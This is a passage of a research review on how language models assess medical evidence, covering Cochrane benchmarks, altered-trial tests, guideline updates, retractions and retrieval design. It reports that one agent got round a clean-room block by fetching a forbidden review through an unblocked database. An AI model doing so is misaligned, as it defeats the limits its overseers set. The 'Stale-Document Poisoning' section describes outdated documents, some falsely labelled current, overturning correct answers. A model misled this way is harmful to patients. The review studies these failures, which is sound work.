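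Every model also gave the wrong answer when asked whether methylphenidate, a stimulant, reduces fatigue in people with Parkinson's disease. DeepSeek V3 said it does, because fatigue scores fell significantly in the group taking the drug but not significantly in the placebo group. This is a common statistical mistake, because the two falls could be almost the same size, with one just reaching significance and the other just missing it. The reviewers found no difference between the groups.

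Polzak and colleagues conclude that all the models lacked scientific skepticism towards low-quality findings. They also prompted each model to first summarize every study's design and population and grade its level of evidence. Accuracy still depended on the certainty of the evidence, and DeepSeek V3's accuracy dropped by nearly 20%.

The two examples support this conclusion better than the overall scores do. The models had only the abstract for 215 of the 329 studies, and abstracts often omit the flaws that lead reviewers to lower a rating. The answer key also discards much of the information in the GRADE ratings. If reviewers wrote that a treatment "may reduce" an outcome, the correct answer was "lower", so a model could get full marks without accounting for the weak evidence. Because "uncertain effect" is mostly the right answer where certainty is low, a model that tended to avoid that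 answer would be less accurate on weak evidence even if it judged every study well.

The result for conflicting studies is also partly a product of how agreement was measured. DeepSeek V3 was right 92% of the time when every study, taken alone, pointed to the reviewers' answer, and 41% of the time when none did. But the researchers used DeepSeek V3 to decide what each study pointed to. For a question with only one study, this "agreement" is little more than a record of whether the model got the question right.

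### What newer models do

Researchers have since moved to harder tasks, in which the model has to find the studies as well as weigh them. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked agents to write a conclusion for each of 268 Cochrane reviews published after the agents' training data ended. In the "clean-room" version, software blocks the review itself and anything published later. But DeepSeek-V4-Pro still fetched one review by using an identification number it remembered and a database that the researchers had not thought to block.

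The scoring breaks each conclusion into single facts. Precision is the share of the agent's facts that the review supports, multiplied by one minus the share that it contradicts. Recall is the share of the review's facts that the agent covers, and the F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall. Suppose an agent states ten facts and covers half of the review's facts. If the review supports six of the agent's facts, contradicts one and doesn't mention three, precision is 0.6 × 0.9 = 0.54, recall is 0.5, and F1 is 0.52.

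| System | F1, review available | F1, review blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.382 | 0.297 |
| GPT-5.1 | 0.344 | 0.300 |
| o3-deep-research | 0.508 | 0.337 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | – | 0.411 |
| Google AI Overview | 0.384 | – |
| OpenEvidence | 0.522 | – |

GPT-6.1 Sol is much newer than the other OpenAI models in the table, and its lead suggests steady but modest progress. The reviewers' own conclusions would score about 0.95. The last two rows are products that the public and doctors already use. Google AI Overview contradicted the review at least once in 56% of its answers, and OpenEvidence did so in 51%, although both could find the review online.

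These scores make the systems look worse than they are, since a true and useful statement lowers precision if the review doesn't mention it. Even two doctors checking the same facts against the reviews agreed only 69% of the time. The agents' logs are more informative. Jung and colleagues examined 20 of them and found that 18 contained errors in combining the evidence, such as overstating the certainty of "very uncertain" evidence or inventing an effect size, while only six contained errors in finding or choosing sources.

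Gumus measured certainty more directly, with 65 questions from 50 Cochrane reviews published between July and October 2026. He tested four recent open-weight agents. When they were free to find the review, they named a GRADE level within one step of the reviewers' in 96% to 98% of runs. But in 19% to 33% of runs, depending on the agent, the sentence describing the effect did not fit the evidence, and in 78% of those answers it was too strong. Mismatched wording was most common with low-certainty evidence, where it appeared in 48% of runs, compared with 10% for high-certainty evidence. For example, an agent would report low certainty on one line and write on another that a treatment "makes little or no difference", as if that were established. A reader who remembered only the second line would be too confident. However, Gumus leaves open whether that phrase should be penalized, and no physician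 had yet checked his scoring rules.

When the review was hidden, the errors shifted toward too little certainty. In a sample of 17 failed answers, ten gave a lower certainty than the reviewers did and two claimed too much. Some of this caution may be justified, because an agent that has read a few abstracts has less evidence than reviewers who have read every trial in full. Many of the agents also ran out of steps before answering, which accounts for part of their lower scores.

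Other studies also find that models extract information well but judge it less well. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) found GPT-5 models indistinguishable from experts at extracting and appraising evidence from papers on microbes and cancer, but the models still needed work on criticizing methods and identifying contradictions. *Evaluating Large Language Models for Evidence-Based Clinical Question Answering* (2025) found GPT-5 only 2% to 6% better than the much smaller GPT-4o-mini on questions about systematic reviews. Both models were weaker at classifying the quality of evidence and spotting discrepancies. They also did better on frequently cited reviews, which suggests they relied partly on memory.

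Reviewers must also avoid counting one trial twice, because investigators often publish several papers about the same patients. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) tested GPT-5.5 and four small open-weight models on repeated reports, reports from the same trial and reports from independent trials. As its title indicates, a model can recognize that two reports come from one trial and still give them too much weight.

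### Trials of heroin and toasters

All of these tests use real treatments, so a model that believes whatever it reads will usually be about right. Mo, Venkatayogi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithfulness vs. Safety*, built a test in which believing the trials is a mistake. They took 203 MedEvidence questions with clear answers and replaced the treatment's name throughout the question and the trial reports, leaving the patients, numbers and results unchanged. The altered set, MedCounterFact, has 809 items of four types.

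| Replacement | Examples | Reason to doubt a positive result |
|---|---|---|
| Made-up word | blirbex, blazik | None, since it could be a new drug |
| Another medical treatment | penicillin, insulin | It usually treats something else |
| Everyday object | bowling ball, SIM card | It is not a treatment at all |
| Poison or illegal drug | mustard gas, heroin | It is known to be dangerous |

The researchers used four prompts. One contained only the question, and the other three also included the altered trials. In one of those three, the researchers also told the model to be skeptical, and in another they told it to act as an experienced clinician and Cochrane reviewer. The model could answer "higher", "lower", "no difference" or "uncertain".

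Without the trials, models answered "uncertain" fairly often. When shown the trials, they gave much the same answers about bowling balls and mustard gas as about the original treatments. The expert role made no difference. The skeptical prompt made "uncertain" more common, but even then, replacing the real treatment raised the rate by less than 13 percentage points on average in every model. The nine models, which included Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5-mini and several small open-weight models, all date from 2025 or earlier, so current models may do better.

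Mo and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 sort the models' written reasoning by whether it acknowledged that the treatment was implausible. Few responses did so openly. One that did called cocaine "highly addictive and toxic" and questioned the article's reliability. Another noted something odd but suggested that "SIM card" might mean a flat, possibly absorbable material. A third calculated the difference between the "ladder" group and the standard group without comment. For poisons, up to 80% of responses gave no indication that anything was wrong when the models were shown the trials.

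The researchers tracked how Qwen2.5-7B represented the word "toaster" as it processed a set of altered trial reports. The model represents each word as a long list of numbers that changes with the surrounding text. The researchers trained a simple classifier to tell treatments from everyday objects using the numbers for each word on its own, then applied it to every mention of "toaster" in the reports. After about six mentions, the classifier consistently labeled "toaster" as a treatment. When they scattered the word among random sentences from other trials, the shift was never complete.

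Mo and colleagues interpret this as the trials overwriting what the model knows about toasters. But the model may only have worked out how the reports use the word, which would explain the shift equally well. In the altered reports, doctors give "toaster" to patients, so a human reader would soon take it as the name of some treatment. In the random sentences, the word has no consistent role. The explanation of "SIM card" also looks less foolish, because the word did stand for a medical treatment.

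### Reporting a trial and giving medical advice

The questions in MedCounterFact begin with "Given these studies", so a model that reports what the documents say can be seen as answering the question it was given. When an altered trial uses a made-up word, the model also has no reason to be skeptical. Mo and colleagues accept that models should generally follow the text they are given, and do not say how models should respond to every altered trial.

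The defense fails when someone wants to know what to do, such as a patient who pastes in a trial report and asks whether heroin would help. As with the swapped genes, an error or a forgery is far more likely than the reported result being true, so the report should hardly change the model's answer. Even someone who only wants a summary would want to know that the text appears to be corrupt.

The most worrying result is therefore how little the type of replacement mattered. A model can be right to accept "blirbex" and to report a trial of mustard gas accurately, but only the mustard gas report needs a warning. Mo and colleagues had another model check the trials for implausible or dangerous content and write warnings, which they added to the prompt. They also tried having the model answer from memory before it read the trials. Both methods made the two small models they tested more aware of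 the problem and slightly more uncertain, but the models still tended to accept the trials.

This result differs from the experiments with edited biological data, in which agents often kept the textbook answer after the data had changed. Differences between the tasks could explain this. Zhang and Li's agents had to calculate a result from raw measurements, and they had already learned an answer to that exact question. Models have no learned answer about how toasters compare with a placebo, and the altered reports state the result in words. A model may be most likely to keep its original answer when it has already learned one and the new evidence requires analysis, though no experiment here varies those two conditions separately.

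### Evidence strength inside the model

A model that describes weak evidence too confidently may not represent the weakness internally, or it may represent it but not express it. In *The strength of clinical evidence is recoverable from language model representations*, Tayebi Arasteh (2026) tried to find out which, using 22 open-weight models with 0.6 to 70 billion parameters. He gave them short clinical claims whose supporting evidence had been graded high, moderate, low or very low. For each model, he trained a simple classifier to predict the grade from the model's internal representation at the end of the claim. He also asked the model to state the grade.

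The classifiers recovered some information about the grade from every model, with a median AUROC of 0.72 (guessing gives 0.5). The grades the models stated had almost no correlation with the correct grade (median −0.03), compared with 0.34 for the classifiers. Showing the models eight examples beforehand barely helped.

Tayebi Arasteh's main comparison, between 47% accuracy for the classifiers and 22% for the stated grades, exaggerates the difference. Of the 3,093 test claims, 1,501 had a low grade, so answering "low" every time would score 48.5%, slightly better than the typical classifier. The classifiers had learned these proportions from more than 14,000 training claims, while the models had no access to them. The correlations are a fairer comparison, and they still clearly favor the classifiers.

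The hidden signal probably does not reflect an understanding of evidence. Tayebi Arasteh found that it came largely from the words in the claims, and that a classifier trained on some medical topics or grading systems did not work on others. The smallest model had the strongest signal, which would be odd if the signal reflected medical judgement. About 96% of the graded claims were findings from single trials, and their grades came from an automatic score for risk of bias. A sentence about what a trial found reveals little about how well the investigators ran it, so a human expert would also struggle to grade these claims.

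The study shows that readers should ignore the grades these models assign to isolated claims. Gumus's agents, by contrast, nearly always came within one level of the right grade when they could read the review that stated it. A tool could use the internal signal to flag weakly supported claims for a person to check, but with an AUROC of 0.69 it would miss many and raise many false alarms.

### Reviews written with AI

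A systematic review takes 67 weeks on average, according to an estimate cited by Polzak and colleagues, so there is a strong case for automating some of the work. AI already does well at the more mechanical steps. *Will generative AI help solve systematic literature reviews?* reports that, in a two-year research program, AI extracted data from papers with 98% to 100% accuracy and selected relevant papers by title and abstract with 89% to 98% sensitivity. People also miss relevant studies, about 13% of them when one person screens abstracts alone, according to an estimate cited in *Position Statement on Artificial Intelligence (AI) Use in Evidence Synthesis* (Flemyng, Noel-Storr and colleagues, 2025), which suggests that AI could act as a second reader.

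A statement setting the policy of Cochrane and three similar organizations allows authors to use AI in a review if they can show that it won't compromise the review's rigor. A person must oversee the AI, and the authors remain responsible for the result. They must also declare any use of AI that makes or suggests a judgement, including assessments of bias, GRADE ratings and text summarizing the strength of the evidence. The experiments above found models weakest at these parts of a review.

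In March 2026, RAISE, a project on the responsible use of AI in evidence synthesis, issued more detailed guidance. According to Cochrane, the guidance sorts uses into five categories, from "acceptable for use" to "not acceptable for use". Search agents, for example, are acceptable for getting a first sense of the literature but not for the formal search. *Responsible use of AI in evidence Synthesis*, a summary of the guidance by the software company Nested Knowledge, says that language models should only supplement human checking in judgements of bias and certainty, and that authors should test them within each review. It adds that human raters often disagree on these judgements, so reliable training examples are hard to assemble. Guyatt (2026), in *GRADE Meets AI*, says that AI can speed up certainty ratings, among other tasks, but considers none of the tools trustworthy, affordable and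 easy enough to use for widespread adoption.

Cochrane is also running its own trial of two tools, Laser AI and Nested Knowledge, which it chose from 48 submissions. The trial will compare AI with the usual two-person process across about 15 review updates and should finish in the second half of 2026, according to Cochrane Caribbean's *Cochrane Launches Pioneering Study to Assess AI Tools in Evidence Synthesis*. It covers screening and data extraction, so even excellent results would not show that AI can judge how much weight a body of evidence deserves.

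For now, anyone checking an AI-written review should spend less time on the copied figures and more on the conclusions. Useful checks include comparing each main conclusion with its GRADE rating, seeing whether several papers describe the same patients, and asking whether "no difference" means the trials ruled out a difference or merely failed to find one. These checks take much less time than redoing the review, and each targets an error that models have made.

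Cochrane Africa's *How is Cochrane advancing responsible AI for evidence synthesis?* warns that current tools could lead to a surge of unreliable and biased reviews. Such reviews would mislead other models as well as people. When Gumus let his agents search freely, they found the relevant Cochrane review in 83% to 87% of runs but retrieved only 4% to 6% of the studies it cited. Of the answers that drew on the review, 2.3% failed, compared with 29.8% of those from runs that never found it. Relying on the review is sensible as long as careful people write it. But if an earlier agent had written it and changed "may reduce" to "reduces", or included a trial that a journal has since retracted, an agent that rarely opens the original studies would be unlikely to notice.

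## Medical guidance that has been revised or has lapsed

Medical societies write guidelines that recommend treatments and tests for particular kinds of patients. They base these guidelines on trials and systematic reviews, and revise them as evidence accumulates. Once a society has replaced a recommendation, it is usually clear which version is current, whereas experts can disagree about how far a single trial should change a belief. Revised guidelines therefore make it easier to tell whether a model has updated correctly.

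Two studies from autumn 2026 each measured one of two opposite failures. A model may not fully adopt a new recommendation when the old one is in its context, or an old document may lead it to abandon a current recommendation it had already learned.

### What a revision can change

Revised medical guidance can change the treatment for the same patient. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (Huang, Quan et al., 2026) describes someone with a 3.5 cm lung tumor that has spread to several groups of lymph nodes in the chest but no further. The staging rules that applied through 2024 classified this as stage IIIA, and doctors might have given drugs to shrink the tumor and then operated. The rules that took effect in January 2025 classify it as stage IIIB, which is usually treated with chemotherapy and radiation without surgery. A model that still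 uses the old rules could steer the patient towards an operation that may not help.

Other revisions should not change a model's answer, and a model that changes it because the guideline is new has overreacted. In another of their cases, a new liver cancer guideline redefined who is at high risk, but a patient with cirrhosis, a clear ultrasound and a normal blood test should still come back for the same tests in six months.

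Test questions can also become outdated. After Huang and colleagues trained a small model on current cancer guidelines, its accuracy on lung cancer cases with up-to-date answers rose from 45% to 58%. Its accuracy on an older set of lung cancer questions fell from 33% to 23%, but Huang and colleagues consider that set's answer key largely obsolete.

Models recall medical guidelines inconsistently. Guan, Jin and colleagues wrote 721 multiple-choice questions for *Large Language Models Lack Temporal Awareness of Medical Knowledge* (2026), each offering the current recommendation, the superseded one, two wrong alternatives and "I don't know". From memory, GPT-5 chose the current recommendation 71% of the time and the superseded one 15% of the time. Accuracy showed a gradual decline for more recent guidelines rather than a sudden drop at the training cutoff, perhaps because newer guidelines appear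 less often in training text. A model may therefore retain an old recommendation even when the new one came out before the cutoff.

Search tools did not reliably fix this. In a separate comparison, GPT-5 scored 79.7% without tools, 85.3% with one set of biomedical tools and 76.6% with another. Guan and colleagues attribute one failure to a conflict between the right guideline, which the model had found, and other documents that a web search had added. Scores like these depend on both finding the new guideline and using it.

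### Recognizing a revision and incorporating it

*Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge* (Zeng, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) tests only the second ability, by giving models the relevant text. Its benchmark, ChronoEvo, contains 1,709 revisions taken from the guideline histories collected by Guan and colleagues. GPT-5 compared successive versions of each guideline, listed the recommendations that had changed, and rechecked each change in a separate step. The revisions fall into 12 kinds. The most common kind, with 541 revisions, adds a new recommendation. Others change a dose, a threshold, the strength of a recommendation or the patients it covers, and 73 replace one recommendation with another.

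In the main test, a model receives the old recommendation and its year, along with an excerpt from the new guideline and its year. It then has to write the updated recommendation directly and concisely. GPT-5 judges the answer on three points:

- Recognition means that the answer reflects the general direction or meaning of the change.
- Clinical correctness means that the answer is consistent with the new recommendation.
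- Full incorporation means that the answer includes every clinically important part of the change, such as who is eligible, the dose, and how strongly the guideline recommends it.

A change from Guan and colleagues' collection shows how these can differ. Patients with rectal cancer often have treatment to shrink the tumor before surgery, and sometimes doctors can then find no tumor, which they call a complete response. A 2021 Spanish guideline did not formally recommend monitoring these patients instead of operating, a strategy called watch-and-wait, and reserved it for clinical trials and individually selected patients. Under the 2025 version, doctors should present watch-and-wait as an option after a well-documented complete response, because cancer outcomes are comparable to those of surgery. The answers below are made up to illustrate the three criteria.

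| Possible answer | Recognized | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reserve watch-and-wait for trials and selected patients. | No | No | No |
| Watch-and-wait is now an option after initial treatment. | Yes | No | No |
| Watch-and-wait may be considered after a well-documented complete response. | Yes | Yes | No |
| Doctors should present watch-and-wait as an option after a well-documented complete response. | Yes | Yes | Yes |

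The second answer is dangerous because it leaves out the requirement of a complete response, so a patient who still has a tumor might skip surgery. The third only makes the recommendation less strongly than the guideline does, and a doctor who followed it would probably do the right thing.

The table below gives the results for six of the 14 models.

| Model | Recognized | Clinically correct | Fully incorporated | Gap between recognized and fully incorporated (points) |
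|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 98.0% | 91.6% | 77.9% | 20.1 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 97.2% | 89.2% | 75.9% | 21.3 |
| Qwen3-32B | 94.0% | 83.0% | 63.2% | 30.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | 94.1% | 82.6% | 60.4% | 33.7 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 94.1% | 84.1% | 59.6% | 34.5 |
| Qwen3-4B | 90.8% | 80.2% | 58.5% | 32.3 |

Some gap is inevitable, because an answer that includes every part of a change also reflects its general direction, but an answer can reflect the direction and still omit parts. The size of the gap is therefore more informative than its existence. It barely shrank between the 4-billion and 32-billion-parameter versions of Qwen3, and MedGemma, which Google trained on medical text, did no better than general models of similar size.

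### What the incomplete answers got wrong

Repeating old guidance can explain at most about one in seven of Qwen3-4B's incomplete answers. GPT-5 found outdated guidance in 5.9% of the model's answers, whereas 41.5% were incomplete. Common errors included leaving out a condition, making only part of the change, and giving the wrong strength or the wrong group of patients.

Outdated content was most common when the revision changed how strong or certain a recommendation was (10.7% of answers), widened the group of patients it covered (10.6%) or narrowed that group (9.2%), compared with 3.0% for additions. After Zeng and colleagues adjusted for features such as the length of the text, the odds of outdated content were still 3.5 to 4.4 times as high for these three kinds of revision as for additions. A lower rate is expected for additions, though, because they seldom replace an older recommendation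 that a model could repeat. Gumus's agents made a similar error with strength, often wording uncertain findings too firmly.

Replacements had the lowest rate of full incorporation. Qwen3-4B recognized 94.5% of them but fully incorporated 41.1%, while it fully incorporated 72.0% of removals, which mainly require the model to drop guidance. The difference between replacements and removals was the only statistically clear one between any two kinds of change.

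Zeng and colleagues also told Qwen3-4B to prioritize the new evidence over conflicting older guidance. Outdated content fell from 5.9% to 4.3% of answers, and clinical correctness rose from 80.2% to 82.6%. Full incorporation rose only from 58.5% to 59.3%, a difference that could easily be chance. This makes sense if most of the errors are omissions, because the model already relies on the new text and the instruction doesn't make it copy the details.

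The test may also have encouraged omissions. The prompt asked for a concise answer, and models were much less likely to fully incorporate a long recommendation than a short one. GPT-5 checked each reference answer against the new guideline's text, but the model being tested saw only an excerpt. If the excerpt lacked a condition that was in the reference answer, the model was unlikely to include it.

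Two surgeons then checked 300 of the answers without seeing GPT-5's verdicts. They judged that 277 recognized the revision and 156 fully incorporated it. Of the 144 incomplete answers, 83 were still clinically correct and 61 were clinically wrong. Only one of the 156 complete answers was clinically wrong, so an incomplete answer is a useful warning sign. These proportions don't carry over to the whole benchmark, because the sample deliberately included extra revisions of certain kinds.

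Someone deciding whether to rely on a model should therefore look first at clinical correctness. GPT-5.6 Sol contradicted the new guidance in 8.4% of cases when given the relevant passage. That is too many for unsupervised use, but much less alarming than the 22.1% of answers that were incomplete.

ChronoEvo reveals little about how models give up a firmly held belief, because the prompt includes the old recommendation and asks for a revision, and the model may never have believed the recommendation. Its results show that models usually accept an official revision but often summarize it loosely.

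### Old documents that overturn correct answers

Ahmed, Galke Poech and Röttger (2026) studied the opposite problem in *Stale-Document Poisoning*. They collected 317 reversals, in which an official source once supported one answer and now supports another. Of these, 87 are in medicine, 100 in law, 60 in software and 70 in online platforms' policies. In law, for example, American courts used to defer to federal agencies' interpretation of unclear statutes under *Chevron*, a 1984 decision that the Supreme Court overruled in 2024. An older document describing *Chevron* is genuine and was accurate when written, unlike the forged passages in earlier experiments.

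The researchers first ask each question without a document. If the model answers correctly, they ask again with a short statement of the old position and its year. They count the answer as flipped if it is no longer correct:

flip rate = correct answers that become wrong ÷ questions answered correctly without the document

The measure excludes questions the model got wrong at the start, so it isolates the harm the document does. An unclear second answer counts as wrong.

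How often answers flipped depended heavily on the prompt, which the researchers varied in two ways. The heading either gave only the document's year or also falsely called it the "most current" documentation. The prompt either gave no instruction about the document or told the model to follow the document if it conflicted with prior knowledge. The table gives the flip rates for medical questions.

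| Heading | Instruction to follow the document | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year only | No | 37% | 30% |
| "Most current" | No | 61% | 34% |
| Year only | Yes | 75% | 66% |
| "Most current" | Yes | 76% | 66% |

The first row is the fairest test of judgement, because a model told to follow a document may only be obeying, as the experiments with short factual passages showed. About a third of correct answers still flipped when the model saw only one dated line. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that the "most current" label is not the cause. The label made little difference when they had told the model to follow the document, but without that instruction it raised Qwen's flip rate from 37% to 61%.

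Larger models did no better in medicine. With both the label and the instruction, Qwen2.5-72B flipped its answer in 85% of cases and Llama-3.1-70B in 91%. Across the four fields and four models, rates ranged from 17% to 91%, and three of the models had their lowest rate in software. Without a document, GPT-5.5 answered at least 92% of questions correctly in every field, but one outdated document overturned 74 of its 83 correct medical answers. The standard prompt in these experiments included the instruction, so GPT-5.5 was probably following it as well as trusting the document too much. GPT-5.5 did much better in the other fields, where outdated documents overturned 12 of 46 answers in law, 2 of 18 in software and 2 of 15 in platform policy.

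When the researchers supplied current medical documents instead, with the same instruction, models corrected 97% to 100% of the answers they had originally got wrong. So models can use documents well, but whether following every document improves their answers depends on how many are outdated. Llama-3.1-8B answered 56 of the 87 medical questions correctly alone, 86 with current documents and at least 19 with outdated ones. On these numbers, following every document helps it until about 45% are outdated. GPT-5.5 already knew more of the answers, so it had far less to gain from documents and needs to be more selective about which ones it follows. If we assume that it would answer all 87 questions correctly with current documents, following every document does more harm than good once about 5% are outdated.

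The small models repeated outdated medical advice even when they could recognize that it might be outdated. In separate prompts, Ahmed and colleagues asked them to label each medical recommendation as current, superseded or uncertain. Llama labeled all 87 old recommendations superseded, yet when told to follow the documents, it gave the old answer to 32 of the 53 questions the researchers analyzed. The labels are weak evidence that Llama knew which recommendations were outdated, though, because it also labeled 39 of the 87 current ones superseded.

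### The same document on two dates

An old document is the right source for some questions. For example, a lawyer needs *Chevron* to answer a question about the law in 2023, but not one about the law in 2025. Ahmed and colleagues tested whether models can tell when a document applies. They chose 50 reversals for which official sources establish when the old position ended. They asked each question twice with the same document and answer options, changing only the date, which was before the reversal in one version and after it in the other.

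The score is the share of old answers on the earlier date minus the share on the later date. A model that always switches correctly scores 100 points, and one that ignores the date scores 0. In two further versions, the prompt also stated when the old position stopped applying, either in a sentence or in a small table. None of the prompts used for these scores included an instruction to follow the document.

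| Model | Dates only | End date in a sentence | End date in a table |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6 | 18 | 42 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 4 | 30 | 28 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 12 | 100 | 100 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 14 | 94 | 100 |

Qwen2.5-72B switched correctly on 6 of the 50 reversals with dates alone, and on all 50 when the prompt gave the end date.

The end date helps so much because it turns a question about medicine or law into a comparison of two dates. Without it, the prompt contains no evidence that anything has changed. A document from 2010 may still be correct in 2025, so the model has to remember both that the position was reversed and when. Models are poor at this. Guan and colleagues asked GPT-5 whether it agreed with an old and a new recommendation as of each year from 2000 to 2026. Its answers switched at the right time for fewer than 4% of the guidelines tested, and 78% of its answer patterns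 fitted no consistent account of the change. The low scores in the first column may therefore reflect missing knowledge as much as poor reasoning.

Ahmed and colleagues also looked for the effect of the question's date inside the two large models. They took pairs of prompts that differed only in that date, using up to 20 reversals per model on which the model's preferred answer already changed correctly. They then copied the model's internal state at the question's date from one prompt to the other. This moved the preference between the two answers by 7.8 units of natural log-odds (34 decibans) in Llama-3.1-70B and 23.1 units (100 decibans) in Qwen2.5-72B. Copying the state at the document's date, which was the same in both prompts, had almost no effect.

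The size of the shift is less impressive than it looks, because the researchers made the copy at the very start of processing, where the internal state is little more than the date itself. This was more or less the same as retyping the date. The date's path through later layers is more informative. In Llama, about 75% of the effect had reached the final position of the prompt, from which the model produces its answer, by layer 39 of 80. Some of the attention heads that carried it there also helped the model compare ordinary dates and decide whether a number exceeded a threshold. The models therefore seem to apply a general ability to compare quantities, and the researchers found no component dedicated to spotting outdated evidence. This fits the behavioral result, because the end date gives the models something to compare against.

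### Ranking documents by date

A retrieval system could avoid the problem by fetching newer documents. Ahmed and colleagues tested this with one current and two outdated documents for each question. Their program took the four documents closest in meaning to the question and ranked them by a simple score:

score = 0.5 × similarity to the question + 0.5 × recency + 0.1 if the text mentions replacing earlier guidance

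When the dates were accurate, ranking documents by date as well as similarity reduced the flip rate by 4.6 to 10.0 percentage points compared with ranking by similarity alone. For GPT-4o on medical questions, the rate fell from 62% to 53%. When the dates were missing, there was no clear benefit. When they were wrong, the program never selected the current document, which was worse than ignoring dates.

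Even with accurate dates, more than half of the correct answers flipped. The formula may be part of the reason, because it scales recency from 0 to 1 over the whole collection. If the documents span 40 years, a guideline that is five years newer scores only about 0.06 higher, which a small difference in similarity can cancel. In an easier test with correct dates, a rule favoring the newer document cut GPT-4o's flipped answers from 16 of 66 to none.

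A stronger preference for new documents would cause other errors, because the latest mention of a recommendation may not reflect the latest change to it. A 2026 article can repeat advice that a medical society dropped in 2024. Yadav, who works for a company that sells memory software for AI systems, tested this problem in *When Old Facts Return* (2026) with 130 software facts, each of which had changed from one value to another. A small model answered 98.5% of questions correctly with the help of a memory program that tracked these changes. When the program read the old statements again, it treated them as new changes, and accuracy fell to 10.8%.

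Yadav restored accuracy to 97.7% by preventing the program from returning to a value it had already replaced. But that rule would fail if the old value became correct again, as when a medical society reinstates a recommendation. The sequence "old, new, old" looks the same whether the last document is repeating outdated guidance or reinstating it, so the program needs information about which documents have the authority to make a change.

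### What a retrieval system must supply

A model can choose between an old and a new recommendation only if the system finds the document that made the change. Searching by similarity can miss it. *Controlling Authority Retrieval* (2026) gives the example of a question about whether a drug approval is still valid. The approval closely matches the question, but the recall notice uses different words and ranks lower. In a software example, the note announcing the fix for a security flaw ranked 420th among 2,300 documents. A system should therefore record which document replaced which, and follow those links whenever it retrieves an older one.

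It should also give the model the period during which each recommendation applied, since this information improved the large models' results in Ahmed and colleagues' test. A publication date gives at most the start of that period.

Such records do harm when they are incomplete and the model isn't told so. Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026), in *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, asked models to check answers that cited a replaced internet standard. The models were given the title, date and summary of both the old standard and its replacement. With a correct record of replacements, four models each caught at least 47 of 48 outdated citations. The researchers then deleted half of the replacements from the record, so that it listed 24 of the old standards as still in force. The table shows how many of those 24 each model caught.

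| Model | Texts only | Record with gaps | Record with gaps and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 | 22 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 | 23 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 | 17 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 | 5 |

The warning stated that the record was incomplete. Without it, three of the four models did far worse than with no record at all, and Claude caught about half as many. Shah and colleagues also tried the accurate wording "no replacement recorded", but it didn't restore the lost catches.

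A missing entry is stronger evidence that a standard is still in force when the record of replacements is more complete. If the record contains 99% of replacements, finding no entry makes the odds of replacement 100 times lower, which is 20 decibans of evidence. If it contains half of them, finding no entry only halves the odds, which is 3 decibans. The models could not tell how complete their record was, so trusting it was understandable, and systems should state a record's coverage when it is known. The warning brought back correct catches but also false alarms. GPT-5.5 wrongly flagged 8 of 48 standards that a newer document had amended but not replaced, as many as when it had no record.

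A system can also require proof before it calls advice outdated. *SentryLine* (2026) describes a question-answering system for cancer care that compares its answers with successive guidelines. The system discards any claim that advice is outdated unless it includes an exact quotation from the newer guideline. This stops the model from relying on a vague memory that something changed, and gives a doctor a passage to check. The requirement guards only against false warnings. If the search misses the newer guideline, the system has nothing to quote and gives the old advice without a warning.

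## Findings that have been retracted

A retraction removes a paper's support for a claim without showing that the claim is false, so the right response depends on what other evidence remains. Journals usually publish nothing to replace a retracted paper, whereas a medical society that revises a guideline supplies a new recommendation.

In the earlier drug example, two independent positive trials raised belief in an effect from 5% to 93%. If a journal retracts one of them because its data were invented, that trial's 12 decibans disappear and belief should return to 46%. A reader who treated the retraction as a negative trial would lower their belief too far, to 15%. If the retracted trial was the only one, belief should return to 5%.

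The reason for the retraction matters too. *Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (Thelwall, Lehtisaari and colleagues, 2025) lists the main causes as plagiarism, duplicate publication, ethical violations, misconduct and mistakes. A plagiarized or duplicated finding may be sound, whereas an invented one has no support. Some findings hold up even when the study contained a serious mistake. In 2018, the *New England Journal of Medicine* retracted a large trial of the Mediterranean diet because the investigators had not properly randomized some participants, then published a reanalysis that reached much the same result.

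### Withdrawing one reason for an answer

Park, Lim and Choi (2026), in *Do Language Models Rethink After Retraction?*, tested whether models can give up a reason without automatically giving up the conclusion. In their simplest task, a model must choose whichever of three candidates has priority or, if none does, the one with the highest score. Suppose A scores 7, B scores 9, C scores 5, and B has priority. The model should choose B. If the user then withdraws the statement that B has priority and asks again, the model should still choose B, who has the highest score. If A had scored 9 and B 7, the model should change its answer to A.

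The other three tasks come from existing tests of reasoning. In bAbI, the model uses reports of people's movements to work out where someone is. In FOLIO and ProofWriter, it decides whether a conclusion follows from a set of statements. One ProofWriter-style example resembles a scientific claim supported by two independent studies. Anne is blue and kind, blue people are quiet, and kind people are quiet. If the user withdraws the fact that Anne is blue, she must still be quiet because she is kind.

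Park and colleagues gave these tasks to ten open-weight models with 4 to 32 billion parameters. The original evidence and the model's first answer stayed in the conversation. After the withdrawal, the model either answered at once or gave a brief reason first. The table shows average accuracy.

| Task | Before withdrawal | Answer should stay | Answer should change | Should stay, with reasoning | Should change, with reasoning |
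|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 100% | 46.7% | 93.1% | 74.5% | 91.8% |
| bAbI | 76.1% | 64.5% | 56.4% | 79.8% | 80.1% |
| FOLIO | 63.1% | 30.9% | 81.3% | 53.5% | 80.9% |
| ProofWriter | 52.7% | 28.6% | 42.3% | 41.2% | 58.4% |

The 93.1% is less impressive than it looks. If a model takes the withdrawal of B's priority to mean that B is no longer a candidate, it will choose A in both versions of the example, which is right when A has the highest score but wrong when B does. Park and colleagues found this mistake in some of the models' written reasoning. Qwen3-14B's scores fit this mistake well, since it scored 17% when the answer should stay the same and 100% when it should change. Llama-3.1-8B scored 91% and 97%, so the average also hides large differences between models.

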